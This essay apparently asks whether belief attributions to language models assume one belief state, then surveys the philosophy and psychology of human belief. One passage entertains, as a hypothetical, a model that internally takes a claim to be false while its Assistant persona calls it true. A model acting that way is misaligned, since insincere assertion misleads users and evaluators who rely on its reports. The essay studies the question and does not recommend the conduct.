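# Whether Attributing Beliefs to Language Models Presupposes a Single Belief State

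## What it means to say that a language model has one belief state

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a large amount of text, to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People who study these models often say that a model believes something, for instance that Paris is in France or that a patient needs a test. They infer such beliefs from the model's answers, from its decisions, or from the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Some safety research depends on these inferences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that evaluators define deception in terms of beliefs, so measuring deception presumes that the model has some. Researchers usually treat all three kinds of evidence as being about one thing, the model's belief. It is an open question whether there is one such thing,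 and whether the concept of belief requires it.

Suppose researchers test a language model on the claim that Lake Baikal holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America combined. In one conversation they ask whether the claim is true, and the model answers "True". In a second they ask how likely it is, and the model writes "60%". In a third they offer a bet that wins two points if the claim is true and loses one point if it is false, and the model declines. They then return to the first conversation and apply a probe, a small classifier they have trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. The probe classifies the claim as false. What does the model believe about Lake Baikal?

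Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in a claim but refuses a 2:1 bet on it, and ask whether this would show that the model has no coherent belief. The refusal is odd because, at 60%, the bet gains an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. More generally, suppose a bet gains *r* points if a claim is true and loses one point if it is false. For someone who cares only about the average result, the bet is worth taking when the probability *p* of the claim satisfies *rp* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2 the threshold is one third, so we would expect a refusal from someone who thinks the claim's probability is below that.

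### Belief, attitude and credence

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). The word implies neither doubt nor reflection. Adults believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk, even while they are thinking about something else.

People believe propositions, which are what sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. An attitude, such as belief, is a way of relating to a proposition, and people can have different attitudes to the same one. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while his neighbour may doubt it, fear it or suppose it for the sake of argument. A belief attribution is the claim that a particular subject believes a particular proposition.

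Many philosophers distinguish belief from other attitudes by its typical causes and effects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts these connections into input, output and internal role. Inputs include perception, as when someone sees a red shirt in good light and comes to believe that it is red. Outputs include actions and assertions. People tend to take a step if they believe it will bring about what they want, and they tend to assert what they believe if they have no reason to hide it. Internally, beliefs serve as premises for further conclusions. People infer each other's beliefs from such signs. When Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, her neighbours conclude that she believes a hurricane may be coming. If they ask her, she will probably agree. The Lake Baikal case is harder because an assertion and a decision, both normal effects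 of belief, are evidence for opposite beliefs.

Belief also seems to come in degrees, called credences. A credence is usually a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A standard way to determine the number is to ask the most the subject would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents, and so has a credence of 0.75 that it is open.

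Credence, betting and plain belief are less closely linked than this suggests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a lottery. A woman with one ticket may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still, many people feel, not believe that it will lose, since she treats the matter as open. Yet she believes that her son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If this description is right, a person's credence in a claim does not by itself determine whether she believes it.

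### What a language model is, for this purpose

A language model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For example, after "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its responses, which turns a program that completes texts into one that answers questions. After that, the weights normally stay the same, regardless of who is talking to the model or what the subject is.

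Conversations with the same model therefore differ for two reasons. One is the context window, the text that the model takes as input, including instructions, the user's questions and the model's own output so far. The other is chance. The model computes a probability for every candidate next token, the software draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. A model that writes "60%" on one run may write "70%" on the next.

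"The model's confidence" can refer to at least three quantities: the number the model writes when asked, the share of "true" answers when researchers ask the question many times, and the probability the model assigns to the token "true" on a single run. The 60% in the Lake Baikal case is a written number. Millière and Buckner report the objections that the written number is itself a random draw, that the share depends on settings the user controls, and that the token probability is the probability of a word, which is very different from a credence in a proposition.

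Between input and output, a language model computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Together they define a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how directions in this space correspond to features of the text. Probes rely on this correspondence. Researchers collect activations for many sentences they already know to be true or false, train a simple classifier to separate the true from the false, and test it on new sentences. If it sorts these correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

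Elicitation, by contrast, is any method of getting a model to reveal a belief through its outputs, using questions, probability reports, bets or choices.

A belief might also belong to a model, an instance or a persona. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, which is a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text in the context window. The Lake Baikal case involves one model and three instances. A persona is a character that a model plays because of its training or its prompt. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an account in which the first stage of training gives a model a range of personas and the later stage selects and refines one, the helpful "Assistant". A user can still ask for another, such as a cautious accountant.

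Some philosophers deny that any of these things literally believes anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for states that resemble beliefs and may or may not be actual beliefs. The puzzle about Lake Baikal remains, because we can still ask what the model quasi-believes.

### Four assumptions

Someone who says that a language model has a single belief state may be referring to any of four kinds of unity. A person can lack any one of them and still have the other three.

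The *one-attitude assumption* is that "believes" names a single psychological kind. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen disputes this for people. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, factual belief guides everyday action and does so well when it is true, whereas "religious credence" (not a credence in the sense above) is tied to group identity and succeeds if it signals membership, whether or not it is true. A student might believe that class is at two and that God is a Trinity. She can recall either belief whenever it is relevant, combine the two in one line of thought, and give everyone the same answer about each, and it is clear who holds them. If Van Leeuwen is right, her two beliefs are still states of different kinds.

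The *one-store assumption* is that all of a system's beliefs are available together for every purpose. The philosophers Elga and Rayo have a word puzzle that counts against it: name an English word that ends in "mt". Plenty of people get stuck, although they know that "dreamt" is a word and would spell it correctly if asked. They can use the information to spell the word but not to find it by its last letters. Such a person is divided only in her access to the information. She still has an ordinary belief about the spelling, and she always spells the word the same way. Some theories of human belief go further and split the store into fragments, each a body of information that guides only some behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that several fragments may then hold copies of one belief. As long as the copies agree, the person's answers and decisions still reflect one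 degree of belief.

The *one-value assumption* is that, for each proposition, a single state or degree of belief underlies all the system's answers and decisions. Suppose a woman sees that the restaurant's lights are on and remembers that today is a holiday. Asked how likely it is to be open, she thinks mostly of the holiday and says 50%. Offered a ticket that pays $1 if it is open, she thinks mostly of the lights and pays 75 cents. Suppose also that she is risk-neutral at these stakes and does the same every time. She has both facts in mind on both occasions, so she has not failed to access either one. Her two estimates are the same sort of state, and both belong to her. But no single credence explains both her answer and the price she pays, because she works out a new one for each question.

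Finally, the *one-holder assumption* is that one definite thing has the beliefs. This rarely causes trouble with individual people, but it can with groups. Suppose the chart on a hospital ward lists a penicillin allergy for a patient. The nurse who made the entry no longer works there, and the nurse on duty has not read it yet, though she would check the chart before any injection. Everyone will act as if the patient is allergic. The ward uses a single chart for all purposes, with a single entry about the allergy, and that entry plays the same role as an ordinary belief. But the believer could be the nurse on duty, the nursing team, or the ward with its chart, and nothing in the example settles which.

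### What the Lake Baikal case could mean

Some readings of the case keep all four assumptions. On one, the model has a credence of 0.6. It answers "True" because that is the likelier of two options, and it writes "60%" because that is its credence. It turns down the bet because it is averse to risk, which Smolin and Wilder allow for in such cases. The aversion would have to be strong, because at 60% the bet is unattractive only to someone who weighs a lost point more than three times as heavily as a gained one. The probe detects something other than belief. On another reading, the model takes the claim to be false, so the probe and the refusal reflect its belief and both verbal answers are insincere. Each reading attributes a single belief state to the model, but the readings differ on what that state is, and each has to explain away two of the four observations.

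Other readings drop one of the assumptions. The answer "True" might express acceptance, a decision to treat the matter as settled for some purpose, as when a scientist builds on a theory without thinking it literally true. The refused bet would then reflect a different attitude. If both attitudes count as belief, the one-attitude assumption is in doubt. A defender can keep the assumption by reserving "belief" for one of them, but then has to say which one and why.

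Another possibility is that the information behind the probe's output reaches the computation that handles bets but not the one that answers questions. The model would then resemble the person who can spell "dreamt" but cannot think of it when asked for a word ending in "mt", and the one-store assumption would be false. The one-value assumption would be false if every prompt could use the same information but still produced its own estimate, say 0.6 for the two verbal questions and less than a third for the bet. The two cases look much alike from outside, but only in the first would giving the question-answering computation the missing information bring its answer into line with the bet.

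On the last reading, beliefs belong to instances of the model. The researchers held three conversations, so three subjects gave the three responses, and their disagreement is no more paradoxical than one between three people. This resolves the conflict between the 60% and the refused bet, but not the one between "True" and the probe's "false", which both come from the first conversation. Assigning those two to different subjects would require separating the persona that answers from the network that produces the persona. *The persona selection model* describes two ways the persona and the network might be related. In one, the network is an agent that wears the Assistant as a mask, and it could take the claim to be false while the Assistant calls it true. In the other, the network is more like a simulation engine, with the Assistant as a character inside it. The Assistant is then the only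 candidate for a believer, and the probe's output needs another explanation.

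## Whether "belief" names one attitude or several

The assumption that belief is a single attitude is already controversial for people. The student's beliefs about her class and about the Trinity may differ in what would make her give them up and in how they affect what she does. If they differ enough, saying only that she believes something leaves out information we would need to predict her behaviour.

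### Three ways to read "believes"

"Believes" could be a general term, like "sibling". Brothers and sisters differ, but they share a feature that makes them all siblings. On this reading, the student's two states can be of different kinds and both still be beliefs in the full sense. All beliefs should then share some feature, and any claim about belief as such should hold for the student's belief about the Trinity as well as the one about the class.

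The word could instead be ambiguous, as "mouth" is when it applies to faces and rivers. Nobody looks for a theory that covers both kinds of mouth. If "believes" works like that, its senses need no common feature, and context determines which one a speaker means. A person could also believe something in one sense but not in the other without contradiction. "The patient and the river both have wide mouths" sounds like a joke, but "she believes that class is at two and that God is a Trinity" does not, which seems to count against ambiguity. This evidence is weak, though, because closely related senses often combine smoothly. "The book is heavy but well written" sounds natural, even though it uses "book" for both an object and a text.

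On the last reading, "believes" names one central state, and people extend the word loosely to others, as they call a wooden duck a duck. If so, careful speakers should back down when pressed ("he doesn't *really* believe it"), and the other states should lack something the central one has. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, describes a widely held view of this sort, on which a belief must respond to evidence in some way. A state that does not is some other attitude, even if people call it a belief.

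The one-attitude assumption is true on the central-state reading and false if "believes" is ambiguous. If "believes" is a general term, the assumption's truth depends on whether "a single psychological kind" means the general kind or one of the specific kinds under it. So two people could agree about everything in the student's mind and still disagree about the assumption.

### Factual belief and religious credence

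Neil Van Leeuwen makes the best-developed case that "belief" names more than one attitude. *The Trinity and the Light Switch* (2026) compares two things he used to believe. He grew up in the Christian Reformed Church, a Calvinist denomination whose members had to believe certain doctrines to belong, including that God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit. He also believed that a particular switch was connected to the light. In the terms of his book *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), his attitude to the switch was a factual belief and his attitude to the Trinity was a religious credence.

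In the book, factual belief has four marks. It is involuntary, so someone who flips the switch and sees the light come on cannot decide to believe that the room stayed dark. It is vulnerable to evidence. If he flips the switch and the garbage disposal starts instead, he loses the belief that the switch controls the light, even if he would like to keep it. It guides action in all settings, so he goes to that switch whenever he wants light in the room, whoever is watching and whatever the occasion. It also governs other attitudes by supplying their background. When he imagines a guest flipping the switch, he imagines the room lighting up.

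Religious credence lacks all four of these properties. Van Leeuwen writes that he gave up the Trinity because he no longer wanted to belong to the church, so he chose to give it up, whereas people do not choose to lose a belief about a switch. No evidence forced him to give it up, and nothing he could observe at home would have counted against it as plainly as a grinding noise counts against the belief about the switch. The doctrine affected what people did in church, such as reciting a creed, but had little effect outside it. Nor does it govern other attitudes, since people who profess that God is both three and one do not revise their logic to accommodate this.

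Van Leeuwen accepts that some people factually believe the doctrines of their religion, since his claim is only about what is typical. He also extends the second attitude beyond religion. The chapter uses the broader term "groupish beliefs" for those that help explain why someone belongs to a group, such as the beliefs that climate change is a hoax and that Trump won the 2020 election. It contrasts these with "mundane beliefs", which explain actions that succeed only if the belief is true.

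Many philosophers have noticed that loyalty and social pressure affect what people believe. Van Leeuwen thinks most of them picture a single attitude that can form under several influences but has the same effects whatever its origin. He proposes instead that people have two "maps" of the world and use them differently. The two views differ over beliefs with the same content but different origins. If one person believes a doctrine because of her evidence and another because of his congregation, the single-attitude view predicts that, other things equal, they will reason with it and act on it in the same way.

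### Varieties of believing as clusters of properties

Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023), in *The Puzzle of Belief*, start from the difficulty of defining belief. Whatever property one picks, some beliefs seem to lack it. For example, believing seems involuntary, since nobody can simply decide to believe that it is Tuesday, but ethnographers describe people who choose their religious beliefs. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo suspect that definitions fail because they treat believing as one thing. Research on memory improved when psychologists distinguished several memory systems, and the same may be true of belief.

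Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo want to keep the concept of belief. One proposal is to replace talk of beliefs with talk of memories and perceptions, which scientists understand better, but believing has to be something more than remembering or perceiving. People sometimes remember events that they believe never happened. People who know the Müller-Lyer illusion still see its two equal lines as different in length, though they don't believe that they are. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo treat believing as a way of processing an idea, wherever the idea comes from.

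We can picture their pluralism as a space in which each dimension is a property that a way of relating to an idea may have, such as being voluntary or sensitive to context. A variety of believing is a cluster in this space, meaning a set of properties that tend to occur together. Researchers would look for these clusters by asking what else is true of believing when it is voluntary, instead of asking whether believing is voluntary.

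A simplified example shows what evidence would support Van Leeuwen's distinction between two attitudes. If each of the four marks of factual belief is either present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. Suppose researchers score a large sample of the attitudes that people call beliefs, and each mark is present in half of them. If the marks were independent, 1/16 of the sample would have all four and 1/16 would have none, for a total of one eighth. If these two profiles instead cover, say, 80% of the sample, the marks tend to occur together, and the difference between the two profiles is probably worth a name. In practice each mark comes in degrees, and the scores could vary continuously, with no gap between two groups. A father who thinks his son is a gifted violinist may ignore some of the evidence, partly choose to be convinced, and still decline to pay for a conservatory. If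 most political and religious attitudes are like his, Van Leeuwen's two attitudes are the ends of a scale.

The method is also supposed to prevent verbal disputes. Imagine two psychologists who agree that a churchgoer chose his creed, that counterevidence does not move him, and that he rarely acts on it during the week. One calls his attitude a belief and the other does not. They disagree only about the word. Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo would have them discuss which properties go together and why, and predict that properties will cluster according to the attitude's function. Most beliefs track the world, some signal membership in a group, and others help a person find peace of mind, so there may well be more than two varieties.

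This leaves the question of which clusters deserve the name "belief". Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo consider it less important than what the clusters are and what they explain, but it matters for belief attribution because someone who uses "believes" to predict behaviour needs to know which cluster the word refers to.

### Acceptance, credence, imagining and alief

Philosophers already distinguish belief from several attitudes that resemble it, so what looks like a second kind of belief might be one of those attitudes instead.

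Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes the classic conception of *acceptance* as the attitude of taking a proposition as a premise in practical deliberation and action. L. Jonathan Cohen wrote a book on it. Michael Bratman stressed that people accept things in one context and not in another. In his example, someone planning a building project is unsure of the cost, so for the budget she takes it as settled that the project will cost as much as the highest estimate. She accepts this figure for planning without believing it, and would name a lower one if a friend proposed a bet on the actual cost.

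Acceptance, unlike factual belief, is voluntary, so it might explain "beliefs" that people choose. Soter suggests that when people seem to have moral reasons to believe something against the evidence, morality requires them only to accept it. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, uses Cohen's distinction to explain the cognitive side of faith. A churchgoer who has chosen to live by a doctrine he finds doubtful might fit Alston's description as well as he fits Van Leeuwen's.

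*Credence* differs from plain belief in the lottery case, where a woman is almost certain that her ticket will lose and still does not quite believe it. How the two are related is an open question. On one view, her credence is a plain belief with a different content, that the ticket has a 0.9999 probability of losing. On another, credence and belief are separate attitudes. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, complains that "degree of belief" is unclear and can mean more than one thing. For the same reason, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo doubt that replacing belief with subjective probability would help. They add that many religious and ideological beliefs are central to people's identities even though those people don't consider them highly probable.

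The difference between *imagining* and factual belief is easiest to see when a child pretends a banana is a telephone and talks to her grandmother. If she really needed to reach her grandmother, she would ask for a telephone, and if she got hungry, she might eat the banana. She still factually believes it is a banana during the game, and that belief explains why she stops pretending. Van Leeuwen thinks religious credence resembles this sort of imagining more than it resembles factual belief.

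Tamar Gendler uses *alief* for an automatic reaction to how something appears, made up of a representation, feelings and impulses. The standard case is a visitor on a glass skywalk high above the ground. She sincerely says that the glass will hold her, yet she trembles and edges back. Gendler would say that she believes she is safe but has an alief with the opposite content. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses another view on which she believes she is safe. It uses "intellectualism" for the thesis that only intellectual states are beliefs, so that she believes only what she says and consciously judges.

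Other philosophers would explain the conflict without a second attitude. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but habitually act as if they were not. He calls these cases "in-between" believing, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person believes it or that he doesn't. Mugg (2026), in *Precis for “From Human Reasoning to Belief”*, gives the example of a self-described egalitarian who leaves a restaurant and hands his car keys to a well-dressed black man, taking him for the valet. Mugg holds that the diner does believe the man is a valet, though he may be unaware of this belief. Depending on the theory, then, the same mismatch between words and behaviour is an alief, a borderline belief or an unnoticed belief. Crane and Farkas (2022) argue in *The Limits of the Doxastic* that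 the mind need not have the structure that several such approaches use to explain the mismatch, one that corresponds fairly directly to the structure of conscious judgement or assertion.

### The argument for two attitudes

Van Leeuwen's chapter contains an argument that does not depend on intuitions about particular believers. It has five premises.

1. People use "belief" to explain two different things: why someone performs an action that will work only if an idea is true, and why someone belongs to a group associated with an idea.
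2. A belief that does the first job has to be largely true. One that does the second has to be distinctive, and it can be false.
3. People tend to process an idea in ways that suit the job it does.
4. The ways that suit the two jobs differ sharply, both in how people form and revise beliefs and in what people do with them.
5. Attitudes are the same or different according to how people process the ideas involved.

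It follows that the two jobs typically involve two attitudes.

The argument relies heavily on the second premise. Beliefs about where candy is have to be accurate, because a person who looks in the wrong box gets none. But a belief that marks off a group has to be one that outsiders don't share. "Fire is hot" would be useless for this, because everyone who has been near a fire agrees. True ideas tend to spread to anyone who comes across the relevant facts, so false ones are easier to keep exclusive. Van Leeuwen's example is the idea that the earth is less than 10,000 years old. Holding this false belief still makes someone a Young Earth Creationist in good standing.

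The next two premises move from the jobs beliefs do to how beliefs respond to evidence and affect behavior. Someone whose belief about the switch resisted evidence would keep turning on the garbage disposal by mistake, whereas a group member who dropped the creed at the first counterargument would not seem loyal. People also recite creeds just to show that they hold them, but it would be a waste of time to do the same for the belief that dogs have tails.

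Someone could accept all this and still deny that different jobs imply different processing. People's minds may be too simple to have a separate way of handling group ideas. Van Leeuwen presents the two attitudes as an empirical hypothesis, and some of the evidence he cites is indirect. For example, Cusimano and colleagues found that people see a belief as less voluntary when they attend to the evidence for it. This finding is about how voluntary people think beliefs are, which may not match how voluntary they actually are.

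The fifth premise is a form of functionalism, the view that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. The premise needs some limit, because people also handle beliefs about a spouse's honesty somewhat differently from beliefs about the boiling point of water, and few would say these are two kinds of attitude. One possible limit is that a difference in processing makes a difference in attitude only if a cluster of many properties changes together.

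### Whether content explains the difference

Neil Levy, the most persistent critic, accepts that people often fail to act on what they profess but denies that a second attitude is the reason. *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017) surveys evidence that the sensitivity to context Van Leeuwen describes is not special to religious beliefs. Levy's later commentary, *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), argues that in "many (but far from all)" of the cases, the content of the belief rather than the attitude explains the odd behaviour.

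For example, students who have taken courses on evolution often reason in ways inconsistent with it. Levy, in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, attributes this to a thin understanding of the theory. Someone who has learned little more than that all life descends from a common ancestor does not know what else follows, so the belief leads them to do little except state it. No one concludes that biology students take a special non-factual attitude to evolution, and the doctrine of the Trinity is at least as hard to draw consequences from.

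Levy explains resistance to evidence by deference. People acquire many beliefs from others they trust, and they may be right to keep them when a counterargument looks convincing. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3, though most people feel sure it makes no difference. When Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer, more than 10,000 people wrote to deride it. A reader who trusts her but cannot follow the reasoning should go on believing the answer, however wrong it seems. His belief is factual even though it resists what looks to him like good evidence.

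Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria, needs a different explanation. Few of the millions of Americans who endorsed it acted on it. Levy thinks that if the polls were accurate, thousands of gun owners within driving distance would have believed it, and some of them would have organised a rescue. He infers that many respondents do not believe what they report. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of Trump's first inauguration and Obama's, and asked which had more people in it. A substantial minority of Trump's voters picked Trump's, which visibly had fewer, probably to express support for him.

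Van Leeuwen and Levy agree more about Pizzagate than their labels suggest, since neither thinks that most of those who professed the theory factually believed it. Van Leeuwen can describe the reports that Levy calls insincere as sincere expressions of a groupish belief. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at what people do without an audience. An insincere respondent has no reason to keep up the theory in private, but someone with a groupish belief might go on elaborating the theory and find comfort in it.

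Van Leeuwen answers the appeal to content by arguing that people will differ in what they do with an idea in ways its content does not predict. For example, two members of a congregation may both profess that prayer heals, yet one refuses medical treatment and the other sees a doctor. The proposition they share cannot by itself explain the difference. Levy can respond that people who assent to the same sentence may understand it in more or less detail, or be more or less confident in it. If the second member thinks prayer has a 75% chance of healing her and the treatment has an 80% chance of working independently of prayer, then by her estimates doing both gives her a 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 95% chance of recovery. A factual believer should therefore see the doctor unless she is certain that prayer will heal her. To support a second attitude, researchers would need to find people who match in understanding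 and confidence but still act differently.

### Whether believers act on their religion

In *Disbelief in Belief*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne argue that Van Leeuwen's description of religious people contradicts a wealth of data on religiously motivated behaviour. Coyne writes in *I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry* (2015), a post on his website Why Evolution Is True, that believers in many circumstances act as if they think their beliefs are true. Boudry and Coyne also hold that incoherence and immunity to refutation are common in irrational beliefs of every kind, so these traits do not indicate a separate attitude.

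Van Leeuwen replied to them in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics* (2016), and in his later chapter he says that factual belief and religious credence guide different sorts of action. Prayer for healing looks like an attempt to heal, and a rain dance looks like an attempt to produce rain, but sociologists and anthropologists have often observed that such acts accompany practical measures and seldom replace them. People who perform rain dances also dig irrigation ditches. If so, much religious behaviour is no evidence of factual belief, and the cases that count are those in which someone relies on a doctrine and has no backup. Such people exist, and Van Leeuwen's account allows him to treat them as factual believers, but his claim about what is typical then depends on how common they are.

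Konrad Szocik, another critic to whom Van Leeuwen (2025) has replied, thinks the contrast depends on a poor sample of factual beliefs. Seeing a tree settles whether there is one, but beliefs about vaccines or a nation's military strength are factual too, and people hold on to them against evidence and draw very different practical conclusions from them. He adds that a religious person who prays for a sick relative is not playing a game. She may conclude that God heard her if the relative recovers, and that God is testing her if not.

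The point about vaccines is more damaging if these beliefs are factual. Van Leeuwen classes the idea that vaccines cause autism as a likely groupish belief, so he would expect it to resist evidence. This risks circularity, since any belief that resists evidence could be classed as groupish for that reason. He can avoid the problem by identifying groupish beliefs through their role in group membership and then checking separately whether they resist evidence. He also does not have to say that the woman who prays feels as if she is playing, because his two attitudes differ in how people process ideas, and people may not notice that difference.

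A further objection concerns conflicts between the two maps. A novelist can imagine a young earth while believing in an old one, and she has nothing to reconcile. But many creationists feel they have to choose, and they reject the geology. This is easy to explain if creationists take the same attitude to both ideas. It doesn't prove that they do, because attitudes of different kinds can also conflict. A traveller who intends to catch the noon train and believes there is no noon train has to give up the intention or the belief. Still, if religious credence resembles imagining, the pressure to reconcile it with science needs some other explanation.

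### The state of the debate in 2026

Van Leeuwen's chapter appears in *The Nature of Belief* (2026), a collection edited by Jonathan Jong and Eric Schwitzgebel. Its contributors disagree on questions as basic as whether beliefs are representations stored in the mind. In his chapter, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel argues that they are not. On his account, to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think. Two people can match such a pattern to different degrees and in different respects, so there may be no exact number of attitudes to discover. How finely to divide the patterns would depend partly on our purposes.

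Mugg, another contributor to the volume, agrees with Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo that psychological kinds are clusters of causal properties, but he concludes that belief is a single broad kind. He holds that beliefs settle a question and combine freely with other beliefs in reasoning, and that people have some control over them because they can redo the reasoning. He describes a man who, after his daughter turns out to have a dairy allergy, redoes his reasoning until he is convinced that almond cheese is real cheese, the answer he wanted. Van Leeuwen treats voluntary control as a sign that an attitude is not factual belief, but Mugg counts the man's attitude as belief. He also counts as belief the attitude of a father in the Gospel of Mark who cries "I believe, help my unbelief!" Mugg says that this father both believes and disbelieves that Jesus can heal his son, with the two beliefs in separate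 fragments of his mind.

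## What the ordinary concept of belief distinguishes

Van Leeuwen and his critics disagree about whether believers take one attitude or two. How people understand belief when they attribute it to each other is a separate question. They might have one concept that covers both believing a creed and believing that a light switch works, or they might have two concepts and call both "belief". Neither answer settles how many attitudes there are, because everyday concepts don't always match the categories scientists use. Cooks reliably tell fruits from vegetables, which helps them plan meals, but botanists have no category of vegetables. Jewellers used the word "jade" for centuries before chemists found that it covered two minerals.

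### "Think" and "believe"

Philosophers usually treat "she thinks that class is at two" and "she believes that class is at two" as interchangeable. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen (2021), in *Does “Think” Mean the Same Thing as “Believe”?*, suspected that ordinary speakers prefer "believe" for religious attitudes and "think" for factual ones. They first examined more than 520 million words of American speech and writing. By their measure of association, "God" appears shortly after "believe that" about 7.6 times as often as chance would predict, but only about 1.2 times as often after "think that".

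They then gave 75 people sentences with a missing verb and asked them to choose between the two. People chose "believe" in 89% of the religious sentences, such as one about Jesus turning water into wine, and in 18% of the factual ones. They chose it about as often for well-known facts as for obscure ones, so doubt or unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the difference.

The evidence about "think" is weaker. When another 80 people could fill the gap with any word, they wrote "believe" in 51% of the religious sentences and 8% of the factual ones. They wrote "think" in 15% of each, and some other word, such as "know", in the remaining 34% of the religious sentences and 77% of the factual ones. So people still used "believe" more often for religious claims when they chose their own words, but they didn't use "think" more often for factual ones. Part of the contrast may be between believing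 and knowing. Saying that someone knows something means endorsing it as true, and many participants may have been willing to do that for George Washington's presidency but not for the miracle.

Sentences about miracles and sentences about presidents also differ in content. To separate attitude from content, Heiphetz and colleagues wrote pairs of stories that end in the same belief. In one pair, two women refuse aspirin because they believe it does not cure headaches. One has tried it many times without success, and the other belongs to a church that teaches that prayer cures illness. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports that participants chose "believes" over "thinks" 74% of the time after the religious stories and 38% of the time after the others. That gap is 36 percentage points, compared with 71 for the sentences that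 differed in content. The two experiments used different materials, but content probably accounts for a good part of the larger gap.

In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) repeated all three tasks in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, with 328 to 388 people per task. Native speakers and anthropologists helped them find a local counterpart for each verb. The table gives regression coefficients. A positive coefficient means people used "believe" or its counterpart more for religious cases than for factual ones.

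| Site | Verbs | Sentences, two verbs offered | Sentences, any word | Stories ending in the same belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | think / believe | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ghana | dwen / gye dzi | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Thailand | kit / chu'a | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China | rènwéi / xiāngxìn | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu | ting / bilif | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The pattern clearly extends beyond English and beyond Christians, since the Thai participants were Buddhist and most of the Chinese ones had no religion. It is weakest in the stories, which are the best test of attitude, and it disappears from them in rural Ghana. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that this may be an accident of the experiment, or that many people in Ghana, where talk of spirits is common, hold their religious ideas in a matter-of-fact way. If the second explanation is right, the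 Ghanaian result supports the claim that there are two attitudes as well as the other four results do, and it is hard to say what result would have counted against that claim.

Another explanation is possible because only one of the two aspirin stories mentions a church. "Believe" often appears with religious words, so participants may have chosen it because the story was about religion, without considering the woman's attitude.

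### Believing for accuracy and believing for loyalty

Vesga and colleagues reduced this problem by testing a broader distinction in three studies with just over 1,840 US adults. They call a belief *epistemic* if it mainly serves to represent the world accurately, and *nonepistemic* if it mainly serves another purpose, such as expressing loyalty. They expected epistemic beliefs to be easier to state as probabilities, because evidence comes in degrees. They also expected people to use "decided whether to believe" and "thinks" when describing epistemic beliefs, and "decided to believe" and "believes" when describing nonepistemic ones.

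In Study 1, 383 participants each read one of eight stories, grouped in four pairs. In one pair, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from the humanitarian organisation he worked for. In the epistemic version, Adam doubts the rumour because it does not fit what he knows about John, and strong evidence would change his mind. In the nonepistemic version, he doubts it because he wants to be a loyal friend, and he would struggle to accept John's guilt whatever the evidence. In both versions, he ends up believing that John did not steal. The other three pairs were about religious faith, a teacher's moral commitment to seeing potential in her students, and a person's wish to be true to herself.

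All three predictions held. The odds of choosing the nonepistemic description were higher after the nonepistemic stories, by a factor of about 1.7 for a plain yes-or-no belief over a probability, 2.7 for "decided to believe" and 2.4 for "believes". For example, if 60% of participants chose "believes" for the Adam who cares about evidence (odds of 1.5 to 1), a factor of 2.4 would raise the odds to 3.6 to 1, so 78% would choose it for the loyal Adam. These effects are moderate, and Vesga and colleagues expect larger ones where content also varies. Participants rated the characters' certainty about equally in the two conditions, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the results, which suggests that the effects did not arise because the loyal Adam seemed surer of himself.

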